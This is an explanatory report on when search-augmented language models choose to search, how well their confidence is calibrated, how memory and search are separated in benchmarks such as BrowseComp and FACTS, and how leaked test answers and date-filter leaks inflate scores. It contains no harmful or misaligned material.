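| Classifier, labels from certainty | 86.5% | 79.2 | 77.7 |
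| Always search | 100% | 79.2 | – |

The version trained on correctness skipped about a third of the searches and lost only 0.4 points. It beat random searching by about 4 points, so it had learned something, though not much, about which questions the model could answer.

Agreement between samples can't show that a fact has changed, since the model with the December 2025 cutoff might name Starmer 30 times out of 30. A classifier can partly compensate by learning which kinds of questions have answers that tend to change. The correctness version searched 95 percent of the time on questions about fast-changing facts, compared with 76 percent for facts that never change.

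### Learning the decision by reinforcement

A search agent has to decide repeatedly whether to search, because each result may not be enough. Many research agents learn to make this decision through reinforcement learning. In Search-R1, a widely copied 2025 design, the agent answers training questions with a search engine and earns a reward for a correct final answer, whether or not each search was necessary. An agent trained this way can pick up bad habits, such as repeating the same query or answering from memory when the question requires current information (*Beyond Outcome Reward*, 2025).

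Later methods add a reward for the decision whether to search. *HiPRAG* (2025) tests for needless searches by asking the model to answer the agent's query without searching. A separate model looks for errors in the steps where the agent relied on its memory.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, use the model's own belief instead. At each step of training, they ask the model separately whether it can answer confidently with what it has so far, and compute:

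belief = P("Yes") − P("No")

The step is consistent if the belief is positive and the agent answers, or if the belief is negative and it searches. The reward for the whole attempt is then:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an agent that confidently answers from a false memory scores 0.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this agent answered 45.4 percent of the questions in seven test sets correctly and made 1.74 searches per question, while Search-R1 scored 39.6 percent with 2.61 searches. The belief reward reduced the number of searches but did not raise accuracy. When Qi and colleagues removed it from a smaller version, searches rose from 1.60 to 2.14 per question, and accuracy barely changed, from 41.7 to 41.9 percent. The gain in accuracy came from other parts of the method, including an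 instruction to check a proposed action before choosing one.

These agents train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the models. They get no practice with facts that changed after their training cutoffs, so they can't learn from this training that a fact they remember well may be out of date.

### Needless and missed searches in 2026

*SAAS* (2026) measured how often agents trained with reinforcement learning searched on questions they could already answer. An agent trained with HiPRAG searched on all of these questions, and SAAS's own agent searched on 45.9 percent of them. All the agents used the same small Qwen model, so the differences come from training.

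Commercial models have been a little harder to test because outsiders can see only their searches and answers. In August 2026, *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gave four of them 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training cutoffs, such as who now runs a certain company, and let them search up to twice.

| Model | Searched | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% |
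| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% |

No model answered any question correctly without searching, so every missed search led to an error. But most errors came after a search. Human annotators attributed 44 percent of Sonnet 4.6's post-search errors to a bad query, 40 percent to poor or outdated sources, and 16 percent to misuse of good evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9 percent when a fixed program searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

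Needless searches were much more common. Kale also asked 783 questions about settled facts from before the cutoffs. Haiku 4.5 answered about 324 of them correctly with search off. With search on, it searched for 243 (75%) of those 324 and for 438 (95%) of the 459 it had got wrong. The needless searches turned 33 correct answers into wrong ones, while the other searches corrected 295 wrong answers. Haiku could therefore partly distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and searching too much did far less harm than searching too little would have done.

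GPT-5 mini searched for 78 percent of the same 783 questions. But in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), the same version of the model searched for only 2 of 200 settled facts. Those facts were common knowledge, and the model answered correctly 99 percent of the time with search off. Kale's questions were more obscure, and they all mentioned a date or period, which may also have prompted searches.

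Pathirage and Srijomkwan found direct evidence that a question's wording affects whether a model searches. They asked 200 questions about news from November 2025, which was after the models' cutoffs as far as they could tell. GPT-5 mini searched for 98 percent of the questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", and for 82 percent of the others. Grok 4 Fast searched for 99 and 77 percent. If this pattern holds, asking who the "current" prime minister is is more likely to trigger a search than asking who the prime minister is.

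A model can recognize that it lacks an answer and still not search for it. Mistral Small had a search tool but did not use it on 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer". Its instructions discouraged searching except for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction because of an error in the test program.

The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues asked to describe 500 people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. It scored 0.85 with search off, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched for 32 percent of the questions. Picking the better of the search-off and forced-search answers to each question would have scored 0.94, but that standard is too high because it relies on hindsight and benefits from random variation between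 answers. Still, letting the model choose when to search did not improve its average score.

Wu and colleagues predicted need better in open models by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Their classifiers for utility were unreliable, as one would expect if utility depends partly on a search engine that the model can't inspect.

### Calibration when the sources change

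A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. For a system with retrieval, this match can hold only for a particular set of sources. With the letters used earlier for the effective boundary, the condition is:

P(correct | confidence = c, W, Dₜ, R, k, b) = c

The accuracy of answers given with confidence c depends on the model's weights, the documents available on date t, the retriever, the number of passages and the search budget. For the question of who is the UK prime minister, 95 percent confidence in "Keir Starmer" was reasonable in December 2025 but is far too high a year later. With the government page in its input, the same model should then assign at least 95 percent to "Andy Burnham".

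Zhou and colleagues showed how much the sources matter by changing only the passages. They used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. With confidence measured by agreement between samples, a Llama model scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. Part of the improvement with a relevant passage comes from higher accuracy, since a confident model that is nearly always right gets a good score.

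Search can also make models more confident in their wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that all three got wrong. On Natural Questions, average confidence in these answers was 88 percent without search, 90 percent with search, and 95 percent after reinforcement learning with search. In mathematics, running code lowered confidence in wrong answers. The researchers attribute the increase with search to noise in the results, but they did not test this separately. A web page about the wrong person does not signal an error as clearly as a program crash does.

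For larger models, the direction is less clear. Kale measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the settled facts and found that search widened the gap from 8 to 21 points for Sonnet 4.6 and from 10 to 17 for GPT-5. Kale attributes this to overconfidence. But Sonnet was right 86.8 percent of the time with search, so complete confidence in every answer would have exceeded its accuracy by only 13 points, not 21. If the figures cover all the questions, the models must also have been underconfident in many correct answers.

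Training can improve calibration. Xuan and colleagues had agents state a confidence q with each answer and gave them this reward:

correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The multipliers β₁ and β₂ set how much an agent's stated confidence affects its reward. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being correct if the multipliers are equal, or by understating that chance if β₂ is larger. The training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68 percent and hardly affected accuracy. The benefit carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to web search.

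A badly calibrated confidence score can still help rank answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), the best model was right only 53 percent of the time when it stated 90 to 94 percent confidence on BrowseComp questions, so an operator could treat a stated 92 percent as about an even chance. But accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70 percent, and more than twice the average when it was above 95 percent.

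That correction would apply only to the documents and search engine the operator had tested. When Lewis and colleagues gave their system a Wikipedia index from the wrong year, the passages were as clear and relevant as those from the right year, so a model would have had little reason to lower its confidence in the wrong answers. Asking for a new estimate after every search, as *DualStake* (2026) does, lets confidence change with the evidence but can't reveal that the whole index is out of date. To detect that, the model needs the date of the index and today's date in its input. The operator also has to measure calibration again whenever the sources change.

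## Separating memory from search in test scores

Suppose a test in December 2026 asks two search agents who the British prime minister is. One has the December 2025 cutoff, searches, and finds Andy Burnham's name on the government page. The other, trained on newer text, gives the same name from memory without searching. Both score a point, but only the first is likely to answer correctly after the prime minister changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training agents by reinforcement learning, describes a similar pair with equal accuracy and opposite behavior.

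Running every question twice, with and without search, sorts the questions into four groups. These invented figures are for a test with 100 questions:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong closed-book | 35 | 30 |

The score with search is 30 + 35, or 65 percent, and the closed-book score is 30 + 5, or 35 percent. The difference of 30 points is the 35 questions gained minus the 5 lost. A reader who sees only the published score of 65 percent can't work out any of these other figures. Even the full table doesn't show whether the agent, when it had search, recalled or looked up the answers to the 30 questions in the top left corner, which it could also answer without search.

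### The FACTS tests

Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by testing each ability with its own questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, presented a set of tests from Google that does so. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short closed-book questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models have probably trained on it, but the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts, and every model uses the same search engine. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. In FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long answer using only a document in its input. (A fourth test uses images.)

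The table shows six of the 15 models, with their ranks among all 15:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 69.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 74.2% (1st) |
| o3 | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 36.2% (14th) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5th) | 77.7% (2nd) | 69.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% (10th) | 73.2% (6th) | 62.1% (5th) |
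| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14th) | 67.9% (7th) | 58.3% (7th) |

A model's rank on memory only weakly predicts its rank on search. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.23, where 1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both and about 0 would mean the two orders are unrelated. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 47 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 4 points above it on search.

Some of that contrast comes from how the tests work. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 percent of the Parametric questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4 percent. GPT-5 mini got about half of the questions it attempted right, so its low score comes partly from declining to answer. The researchers also removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and, from one group of questions, those that a Gemini model could answer with search. This probably lowered the search scores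 of the Gemini 2.5 models, and 2.5 Flash came last.

The Search test does not fully exclude memory either. Cheng and colleagues note that a question is certain to require search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data, which is hard to guarantee for models with different data and cutoffs. A larger model may know answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35 percent fewer on Parametric. Better memory could explain part of the Search improvement.

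On 25 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Search (85.6 percent) and Parametric (78.9 percent), according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-5.2 led Grounding (76.2 percent). Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models.

### A search test without search

OpenAI designed BrowseComp, the source of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, to measure web browsing. Its 1,266 questions combine many obscure clues. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested how many of them models could answer without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4 percent. Across six models and four tests, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 percent and averaged 38.9. One of the four tests consists of expert academic questions, where a high score without search is less surprising.

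Other tests have similar baselines. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 38.6 percent without tools and 63.2 percent with them on browsing questions that involve images. Researchers who skip the closed-book run can easily overestimate how much of a test is new to the model. The closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* contradict the assumption in *DeepStress* (2026) that the documents in BrowseComp-Plus are too recent for current models to know. *DeepStress* relies on that assumption to treat BrowseComp-Plus as free of conflicts with memory.

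These scores are generous, however, because a model got credit for a question if any of its four attempts was correct (pass@4). MiniMax scored 44.5 percent, but its average accuracy per attempt could have been anywhere from about 11 percent, if it was right only once on each credited question, to 44.5 percent, if it was right all four times. The instructions also told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. A detailed BrowseComp question gives a model many clues to guess from, so a correct answer does not show that the model learned it in training.

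### Subtracting the closed-book score

Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with tools seems a natural way to isolate search. On BrowseComp, again with four attempts, the figures for two models are:

| Model | Closed-book | Gain from tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 28.5 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.4 | 49.4 | 69.8 |

MiniMax's total is 3.2 points higher than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek gained 20.9 points more from search. MiniMax had already answered 44.5 percent of the questions from memory, so it could gain at most 55.5 points, while DeepSeek could gain 79.6. DeepSeek's larger gain therefore doesn't show that it is much better at searching. MiniMax achieved 51 percent of its possible gain and DeepSeek 62 percent. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the questions MiniMax could not answer from memory were probably harder on average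 than those DeepSeek could not.

The two closed-book runs also differed in their reasoning settings. DeepSeek answered with reasoning switched off, while the GLM, Kimi and Seed models reasoned first and MiniMax used its default behavior. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can recover many facts that a model fails to recall directly. DeepSeek's closed-book score is therefore probably too low, which makes its measured gain from tools too high.

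Even with better baselines, memory and search would be hard to separate, because an agent uses its memory to search. One *LiveBrowseComp* question asks for a film made by two production companies, one of which takes its name from a 1970s method of financial planning in which every budget starts from zero. A model that remembers the term "zero-based budgeting" can search for a company with a similar name. If the model doesn't know the film, it scores zero closed-book. Subtracting that score from its score with search credits the whole answer to search, even though the model used its memory to write a good query.

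Subtracting an agent's score without tools from its score with tools can also understate how well it searches, because the difference leaves out answers it could have found by searching but already knew. The difference measures what tools add to a particular model on particular questions. That helps someone decide whether to pay for search, but it does not rank models by how well they search.

### Searching after the evidence is gone

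The researchers next kept the search tool on but deleted every document that supported a correct answer from its collection, a fixed set that Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus. The irrelevant and superficially relevant documents remained. All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tool. Their average pass@4 fell from 26.1 percent closed-book to 6.2 percent with search. MiniMax fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3 percent.

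*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that agents guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, so the search fails when they find no confirmation. But an agent that depended entirely on its memory would have kept its closed-book score. These agents abandoned answers they could produce when asked directly, so they gave more weight to the search results, or the lack of them, than to their memory.

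The remaining documents could have caused much of the fall. They include pages that resemble the question but support no correct answer, so the condition measures the effect of misleading text as well as the effect of losing evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant passages can make a small model miss most of the questions it would otherwise answer correctly, even when it isn't searching.

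The instructions may explain some of the rest. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that found no support for its guess and declined to give it was following that instruction, but its refusal counted as an error. Models that ran out of steps or space were then prompted to answer from the information they had gathered, which in this experiment could not support the right answer.

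Discarding a correct but unconfirmed memory is a problem when an agent is answering quiz questions, but it may be what the operator wants in a system that gives medical or legal information. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to use the same prompt in both runs, add a run in which searches return nothing, and count refusals and wrong answers separately.

### Where the queries come from

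For more direct evidence, the researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of the queries from every model were model-originated, and the share rose above 60 percent in later rounds.

This shows that memory and reasoning strongly influence the search, but not that the agent already knows the answer. A query for "zero-based budgeting" would probably count as model-originated, even though the question requires the agent to recognize the term. Agents can also form hypotheses on purpose, as in the search method proposed in *Explore Before Committing* (2026), which explores several before settling on one. The paper also warns that a wrong first candidate can easily mislead an agent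 on BrowseComp questions. A high share of model-originated queries could therefore come from good guesses that the agent tests or from bad ones that it keeps pursuing.

The agents also made poor use of the evidence they found. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the researchers checked whether the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. It appeared 24.7 percent of the time for GLM 5.1 and 32.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, with the other two models in between. Some of the unused documents may have repeated what the agent had already found, and agents may have used others later. Even so, the low rates suggest many errors happen after a successful search.

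### Facts from the last 90 days

To make memory less useful, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes, and removed events that had received wide coverage. Annotators then combined each event with other clues. Reviewers rejected a question if they could replace all the recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

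All 11 models scored below 2 percent closed-book. The table shows their scores with search, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |
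| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |

A separate group of people tried questions from both sets with ordinary web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. The researchers conclude that the two sets are equally hard to search for and that the models' scores fell because the models could no longer rely on memory. The number of search rounds supports this. On BrowseComp, models answered many questions correctly within a few rounds, as would be expected if they already suspected the answer. On the new questions, they rarely succeeded so quickly.

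If memory had inflated the old scores, the models with the best closed-book scores should have fallen most. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax had by far the highest closed-book score and fell 32.4 points, but GLM 5.1 fell 34.1 with a closed-book score about half as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 had similar closed-book scores, but one fell 23 points and the other 30.

The change in rankings is also smaller than it looks. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two tests, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. The same three models lead both lists. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the correlation calculated from the table would be 0.92. Eleven models are too few to show that BrowseComp rankings are unreliable in general.

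People scored 31 percent on the new questions, and eight of the 11 models scored higher.

### Recent facts and obscure facts

The new questions are both obscure and recent, and either property could explain the lower scores. Testing models on recent but widely reported events helps separate the two explanations. For *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) generated questions from news articles about major events and checked 200 of the questions by hand. The events took place in November and December 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

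Without search, GPT-5.2 answered 21.5 percent of these questions and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 10 to 12 percent, depending on whether it reasoned first. With up to five searches and five page visits, GPT-5.2 reached 74.0 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 83.0 to 84.5 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 37.6 percent on *LiveBrowseComp*, even with a much larger search budget.

Models can therefore search well for events absent from their training data if the web covers those events well and the question is clear. Much of the difficulty in *LiveBrowseComp* must come from obscure pages and complicated clues. People found its questions no harder than BrowseComp's, but a person using a browser may reach pages that an agent misses when it has only one search service and a page reader. Leaked answers on the web may also have raised the models' scores on BrowseComp.

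Some correct closed-book answers about new events were educated guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela, several models guessed the CIA from its history of covert operations. A question about a recent fact is a better test of search if the answer is hard to infer from older facts.

Tests that are merely about changing facts do much less to prevent models from answering from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5 percent closed-book on *LIVENEWSBENCH* but 74.3 percent on FreshQA, an earlier test whose questions stay the same while some of the answers change. On FreshQA's fast-changing questions alone, it scored 46.8 percent.

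### A later model and a limit on searches

All the models in *LiveBrowseComp* came out between late 2025 and spring 2026. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Software agents wrote the questions from web pages, and every answer depends on a fact from 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 46.2 percent on the English questions with tools and 9.0 percent without them. People solved 22 percent of a sample within two hours. Human reviewers checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8 percent passed every check, so some of the models' errors may be due to faults in the test.

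A closed-book score above zero does not prove that a model's training data contained the facts. DeepSeek V3.2 came out in December 2025, before any of the new facts, yet it answered 6.3 percent of the English questions correctly without tools, more than any other model except Claude Opus 4.8. It had written the questions, which may have made it unusually good at guessing the answers.

The limit on tool calls had a large effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 calls per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5 percent of the English questions and scored 16.5 percent. At the next setting down, it exceeded the limit on 38.8 percent and scored 34.5 percent. The weights were the same, so the lower score does not mean that the model knew less or wrote worse queries. The limit may also explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below V3.2 on this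 test but slightly above it on *LiveBrowseComp*, which allowed 250 steps.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their test program with the developers' own search services on *LIVENEWSBENCH*, GPT-5.2 rose from 74.0 to 90.0 percent with OpenAI's service, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0 to 40.0 percent with Anthropic's. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its tool requests in the wrong format on 44 percent of the questions, so its score of 48.0 percent partly reflects formatting errors.

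This makes it hard to compare the BrowseComp scores that developers publish. The highest on LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page is 92.1 percent, recorded in October 2026 for a system that could take up to 500 steps and compress its earlier notes when they grew too long. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-focused model, warns that its BrowseComp comparison is not strict because the models ran in different software. A score of 92 percent shows that such a system can answer nearly all the questions, but a closed-book run is needed to show how many the model could answer without searching.

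### Changing only the search tool

A fair comparison keeps everything the same except access to search. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, comes close. Five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, attempted 26 tasks eight times with search and eight times without. The budgets and prompts were the same, apart from a short section of the prompt on whether the model had web access. All searches used a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, so the available pages did not change between attempts.

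In a follow-up, the researchers told two of the models to research earlier work before writing any code. This instruction could improve results even without a search tool, by prompting a model to recall useful methods, so the researchers also told a control group without web access to research from what it already knew. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of the web from the benefit of being told to prepare. The closed-book and search runs in *LiveBrowseComp* lacked this control, since one prompt encouraged guessing and the other discouraged it.

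Researchers can also score the search itself. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the labeled evidence each agent retrieved. Memory still affects this score because an agent can use what it knows to choose queries, but an agent that recalls the answer and never searches gets no credit for finding evidence.

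## Test answers and later facts that reach a model through search

A search agent can find the answers to the test it is taking. Suppose someone posts a test's questions and answers on a forum, including the question about the prime minister. An agent that gets Andy Burnham's name from the forum has copied the answer key instead of doing the research the testers wanted to measure, such as finding his name on the government page.

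### Contamination in training and in search

Contamination usually means that test questions got into a model's training text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes this as accidental and notes that it is surprisingly hard to define which examples count as contaminated. This kind of contamination can't increase once training ends, because the weights no longer change.

Contamination through search can begin after the model is finished and grow as copies of the test spread online. An agent could therefore score higher on a test in December than in June even if the model has not improved.

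Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define it as the retrieval of text that contains clues to an answer because the text derives from the test. The government page also contains the answer, but finding it is ordinary research because the page doesn't come from the test.

Researchers ran three of Perplexity's search agents on SimpleQA and two tests of expert knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained the test's name from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. This happened on about 3.4 percent of HLE questions, 1 percent of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4 percent of GPQA questions.

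On HLE, one agent scored over 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and another over 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. If that figure is in percentage points, leaks on 3.4 percent of the questions raised the total score by only about half a point.

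The true effect could be larger, because the address check missed copies on other sites. Limiting searches to pages from before each test's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. The excluded pages may have contained more copies of the tests, but also legitimate new information.

### Three grades of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated leaks by how much they reveal:

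| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link to a site that may host the test | Patterns in the web address |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source text, but no answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its correct answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks the page against both |

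The first detector is very broad. Its patterns include all of GitHub, a large code-sharing site, as well as the words "test", "quiz" and "question", so a page about a blood test could count as benchmark metadata. The answer detector is more precise. In a hand-checked sample from one question set, it caught 83 percent of the leaks with no false alarms, though the sample contained only a few leaks.

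Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because its full search record is available. The agent answered six sets of questions, five medical and one from the biology and chemistry part of HLE. The last column covers every question for which the agent found a leaked answer, whether or not it also found a page with the question alone.

| Question set | Correct, search off | Correct, search on | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct when the answer leaked |
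|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 | 97.1% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 | 97.6% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 | 73.9% |
| HLE subset | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 | 100% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 | 88.9% |

The paper's main estimate is that contamination raised scores on the HLE subset by up to 4 percent. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8 percent) and its score on questions where no benchmark links came up (20.8 percent). But answers leaked on only three of the 149 questions, so the leaks could have added at most 2 percentage points. The agent got 21 of 72 questions right when benchmark links came up and 16 of 77 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

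This method assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA, accuracy was lower on questions with benchmark links (88.0 percent) than on those without (92.8 percent), so the same reasoning would imply that contamination lowered the score. A more likely explanation is that the agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to come across such links.

Contamination may have mattered more on MedMCQA, where almost a quarter of the answers leaked. The leaks added about 2.5 points to the agent's score if it would otherwise have done as well on those questions as on the rest, or about 5.4 points if it would have done only as well as it did on the whole set without search. Blocking the pages with the leaked answers and rerunning the questions, as Han and colleagues did, would give a better estimate.

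Wang and colleagues also report 72.7 percent accuracy on the 22 MedXpertQA questions with a leaked answer and no separate leak of the question. This contradicts their statement that accuracy exceeded 95 percent after an answer leaked, however difficult the test. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that other websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, so an agent that copies the letter "C" may choose the wrong option.

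Tracking the agent's tentative answer within a single search avoids comparing different questions. On MedQA, that answer was correct 7.7 percent of the time just before an answer leaked and 89.7 percent one step later. The researchers counted steps with no tentative answer as wrong, so the true change was probably smaller, but the leaked pages clearly affected the agent's answers.

They also tested commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 97 percent with search off and 99 percent with search on, so the leaks could have added little to its score. The same rate of leakage could raise scores far more on a harder test.

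Valyu, an agent that seems to search mostly curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, it had leaks on 65 or 78 of 100 questions (the paper gives both figures). If the agent found the original abstract, it did what a doctor with the same question would want to do. That is a problem only if the test is meant to measure reasoning without the source.

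### Corrected BrowseComp scores

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, because some answers had come from benchmark materials. The best score for a single agent fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after the company marked three more answers wrong. For a multi-agent system, the company flagged 11 answers, blocked the sources and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

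Each correction equals three of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Anthropic made larger corrections to Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, lowering the single-agent score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent and the multi-agent score from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. In the multi-agent test, the agents retried the 11 questions with flagged answers and got only five right.

The reruns show that an agent can sometimes use legitimate research to find an answer it first got from a leak, so marking every flagged answer wrong can make the score too low. Rerunning only the flagged questions also introduces a bias, though a smaller one, because a new attempt may succeed or fail by luck.

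These corrections cover only leaks that Anthropic's earlier checks missed, so they don't measure all the contamination. They are far smaller than the share of BrowseComp questions that models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered without searching.

### Pages from after the forecast date

Search can also reveal the answers in forecasting tests. The safest way to test a forecasting model is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but this can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, where the model "forecasts" events that have already happened. For example, a tester might ask whether Keir Starmer will still be prime minister on 1 August 2026 and restrict the model to information from before 1 July. A single page about Burnham becoming prime minister on 20 July would give away the answer.

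Search engines cannot reliably limit results by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains that websites update old pages without changing the date, that a sidebar can show today's headlines next to an old article, and that the search engine may be unable to determine when a page first appeared. Even if every page is old, the ranking can reflect later events. A Google search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

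El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they collected about 100 pages from Google that were dated before the question opened. They repeated the search on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

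| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rating model's ratings exactly matched human labels on 76 percent of 134 pages, and most mismatches were between neighboring ratings. Older pages have had more time to change, and almost half the pages for questions that opened in 2021 contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for questions that opened in 2025.

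Some pages leaked the answer by omission. One question, posed in 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of their relations that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. A filter that checks only for statements of the answer would miss such leaks.

To measure how leaks affect forecasts, the researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. But the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer, and they gave the model the leaking pages without the other results. The experiment therefore shows how much leaks can help, but it doesn't measure how much they improve scores in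 an ordinary test.

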